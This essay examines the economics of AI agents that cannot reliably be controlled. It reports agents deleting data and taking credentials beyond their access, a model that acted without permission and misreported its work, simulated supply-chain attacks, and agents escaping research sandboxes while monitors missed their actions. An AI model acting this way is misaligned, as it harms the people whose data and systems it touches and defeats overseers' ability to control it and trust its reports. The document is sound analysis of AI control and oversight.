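Most failures that customers have reported are less dramatic. Tom's Hardware reported one in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes, and came back from lunch to find that it had accidentally deleted the notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from an online backup.

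In a more serious case in April, a coding agent running Claude deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found other credentials in an unrelated file and used them to delete the storage that held the database. Tom's Hardware reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

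In both cases an agent deleted something it shouldn't have, but the possible damage was very different because it depended on how much the agent could access and whether there was a safe backup. An employer can often change access and backups more easily than the model's behaviour. But keeping an agent away from everything important also limits the important work it can do.

### Do better models obey less?

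GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, is the clearest example of a model that became more capable but less obedient. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less accurate in telling users what it had done, which makes any supervision harder.

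OpenAI had been trying to fix what it calls "model laziness", where a model gives up before finishing a task. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. An employer wants an agent that works around a broken link without asking for help but doesn't bypass access restrictions. OpenAI found it hard to train a model to get past obstacles like broken links without also training it to bypass restrictions.

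The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar pattern among earlier models. It tested whether agents would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) without being asked to. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do so than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in simulations that affected no real systems. The difference may partly reflect skill, because a less capable model may have tried to attack and failed.

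But capability doesn't fully explain whether agents obey. The internal model behind the attack on Hugging Face was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in the same tests but accounted for only about 5% of the activity that METR and Redwood studied. Some of that difference may come from how many agents ran on each model. If the rest comes from training, developers could improve obedience without giving up capability. OpenAI still plans to use the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and to train it again with rewards for staying within its instructions.

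Models' capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR has had trouble scoring models that cheat, and did not consider its June estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon robust. An employer would need to know how long an agent can work by itself and how often it oversteps its instructions, and neither figure is very reliable for the newest models.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because the company gave up a product launch rather than sell an agent that didn't stay within its limits. But OpenAI judged the model against its own standard, and customers never got to decide whether to accept the extra risk in exchange for better work.

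### What safeguards have achieved

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without many of the protections that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later repeated the kind of test involved and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls could make the model more than 100 times less likely to break into the surrounding computer systems. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. These results suggest the incident is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer should expect, though they come from the company that sells the product.

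Monitoring worked faster the next time than it had in July, when OpenAI took days to notice anything. On 20 September an agent in training got onto the internet and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That is still a long time, because such an agent could delete a database in seconds.

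OpenAI then paused training, testing and most tool use for its most capable models for 11 days in September. It had already paused some training in August, when it moved resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The company says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

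The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

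Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company now monitors most of its internal use of advanced agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model it released in September, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low. This is the seller's own rating, and it is compatible with the earlier incidents because a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can still delete the wrong file.

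Developers can make agents considerably easier to control. It is less clear whether they can do this faster than they make agents more capable, because each new model can find flaws that the previous one couldn't. OpenAI tested its safeguards in September against the agents of that time, so the results are weaker evidence of how well those safeguards would work on agents in 2028.

### The cost comparison with more at stake

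In the earlier example, a worker cost $46 an hour, while the AI cost $4 for compute and $11.50 for checking. That left $30.50 an hour to cover failures, each of which did $1,000 of damage.

An agent with the passwords to a customer database might do $100,000 of damage instead. But the employer may not have to pay for all of it, so

> break-even failure rate = $30.50 / (damage × employer's share of the damage)

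| Damage from each failure | Employer's share | Break-even failure rate | Hours of work per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | All | 3.05% | 33 |
| $100,000 | All | 0.03% | 3,279 |
| $100,000 | One tenth | 0.3% | 328 |
| $100,000 | One hundredth | 3.05% | 33 |

If the employer pays for all the damage, it can accept only one failure by the agent in about 19 months of full-time work. If other people bear 90% of the damage, the employer can accept one failure every eight weeks. If they bear 99%, the employer can accept failures as often as it could when the agent was able to do only $1,000 of damage.

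Once again, counting the worker's own mistakes makes only a small difference. If a person with the same passwords did $100,000 of damage once every 10,000 hours, the break-even rate for an employer that pays in full would rise from 0.03% to 0.04%.

A hundredfold improvement in control, like the one OpenAI reports, would just offset the increase in damage from $1,000 to $100,000. An employer would then be as willing to give an agent the passwords as it had been to let the agent draft letters. Better control can therefore threaten more jobs, because it makes AI worth using where mistakes are expensive.

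Anthropic's figures suggest that serious incidents may already be rare enough for many employers to accept. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about 0.002%. If each run replaced an hour of human work and nothing else went wrong, AI would be cheaper even if each incident cost $1.4 million. This comparison is very rough, because the agents were not working under normal commercial conditions. Most of them probably never had a chance to reach the internet, which would lower the rate, but they also lacked the safeguards of commercial products, which would raise it. The reviewers were also looking for break-ins, so they may have missed other failures, such as deleted lecture notes.

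Averages can also mislead employers because they don't show whether mistakes happen together. A thousand employees are unlikely to all do the same foolish thing at once, but a thousand copies of one model have the same weaknesses. If the copies can communicate, one agent's bad idea can spread, as it did to 700 agents in July. A firm that could easily afford one $100,000 mistake every few months might not survive several hundred at the same time.

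### When poor control protects jobs

Employers who can't reliably control an AI system have a reason to keep human workers if they can foresee the damage it might do and would have to pay for it. For example, a hospital that would have to compensate patients for wrong drug doses has good reason to keep its pharmacists, even if an AI system is right 99% of the time.

The employer may also keep people to do the dangerous part of the job. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time and would do $100,000 of damage with full access, which works out at $1,000 an hour. The employer could instead limit its access so that a failure costs only $1,000, and have a person spend 20 minutes of each hour on the tasks that need full access. Each hour would then cost

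> $4 + $11.50 + $15.33 + $10 = $40.83

which is about $5 less than the worker's $46. The person still does 35 minutes of work in every hour, including the 15 minutes of checking. Many firms seem likely to use AI this way while agents remain unreliable, and it looks more like augmentation than automation.

Employers can still face pressure to automate when they can't reliably control AI agents, if other people bear most of the damage. For example, if an agent with full access fails 0.2% of the time and the employer pays a tenth of the damage, the agent costs the employer $35.50 an hour. The employer saves $10.50 an hour by dismissing the worker, while other people lose $180 an hour. Society would be better off if the worker kept the job, but the people who would lose from the switch have no say in it.

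Firms and managers could escape the consequences of damage their AI agents cause. A firm with $10 million in assets that causes $100 million of damage can go bankrupt and leave its victims with the remaining losses. Victims may not know whose agent harmed them. A manager may expect to have changed jobs before the damage appears, like Wiener's industrialist who takes a quick profit and gets out before the crash.

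Courts and regulators can reduce the problem by making firms pay. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, and argues that responsibility should follow the people who gave an agent its instructions and authority. California is asking for damages from OpenAI, as well as an order to stop the conduct it complains about. If such cases succeed and victims recover everything they lose, an employer that had tolerated one failure in 328 hours would tolerate only one in 3,279. Liability law would then protect some jobs, although that isn't its purpose. (Giving AI systems rights and property of their own, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would be another way to make somebody answerable.)

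Liability works less well when the damage is too large for anyone to pay for. If agents disabled a power grid, the developer and the employer might both go bankrupt before they had compensated everyone. Firms would therefore take too much risk even under a strict law, and only rules about how they may use agents would help.

### Supervision as human work

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that controlling AI will replace some of the jobs it takes away. In the original example, each hour of AI work needs 15 minutes of human checking, so one person can supervise four agents. But if everyone who lost a job became a supervisor, employers would need four times as much work done to keep them busy. If better agents needed only three minutes of checking an hour, employers would need twenty times as much. The need for supervisors also shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, since the purpose of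 making it reliable is that people don't have to watch it.

AI can do much of the supervising too. Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts in its search, which would have taken one person about 74 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript. OpenAI's monitors are also AI systems. They alert engineers when something looks wrong, and the company eventually aims to make shutdowns fully automatic in the most severe cases.

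People would still have to decide what the monitors should look for, investigate serious alerts and check whether the monitors were missing anything. This is skilled work, and there might be a lot of it, but a paralegal who lost her job to an AI agent is not necessarily qualified to do it. Using versions of the same model as both agent and monitor is also risky, because they may have the same blind spots.

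People might keep more of this work than one would expect from the numbers, for two reasons. The law may require a person to take responsibility, as it does for prescriptions. And if AI monitors turn out to be unreliable in important cases, employers who bear the damage will pay for human monitors. In both cases, people would be needed because AI can't be trusted with the work, even if it is able to do it.

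### Promises to slow down

Developers find it hard to put control ahead of competition, even when they have promised to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a clear example of the pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since a company founded to make AI safe was unwilling to stop alone.

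By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for slower development. According to an OpenAI report quoted by Engadget, the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed "for much longer". Anthropic's call doesn't quite reverse its February refusal to slow down by itself, because the reason for that refusal would disappear if all companies slowed down together.

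Nobody has yet agreed to a binding slowdown in AI development. The major developers signed a White House agreement on responsible development, but KPBS notes that it can't be enforced. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Sam Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

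OpenAI twice paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals, so competition doesn't prevent every pause. But the training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and customers could keep using its existing products. A pause long enough for a competitor to take those customers would be a much harder test of whether a developer is willing to put control first.
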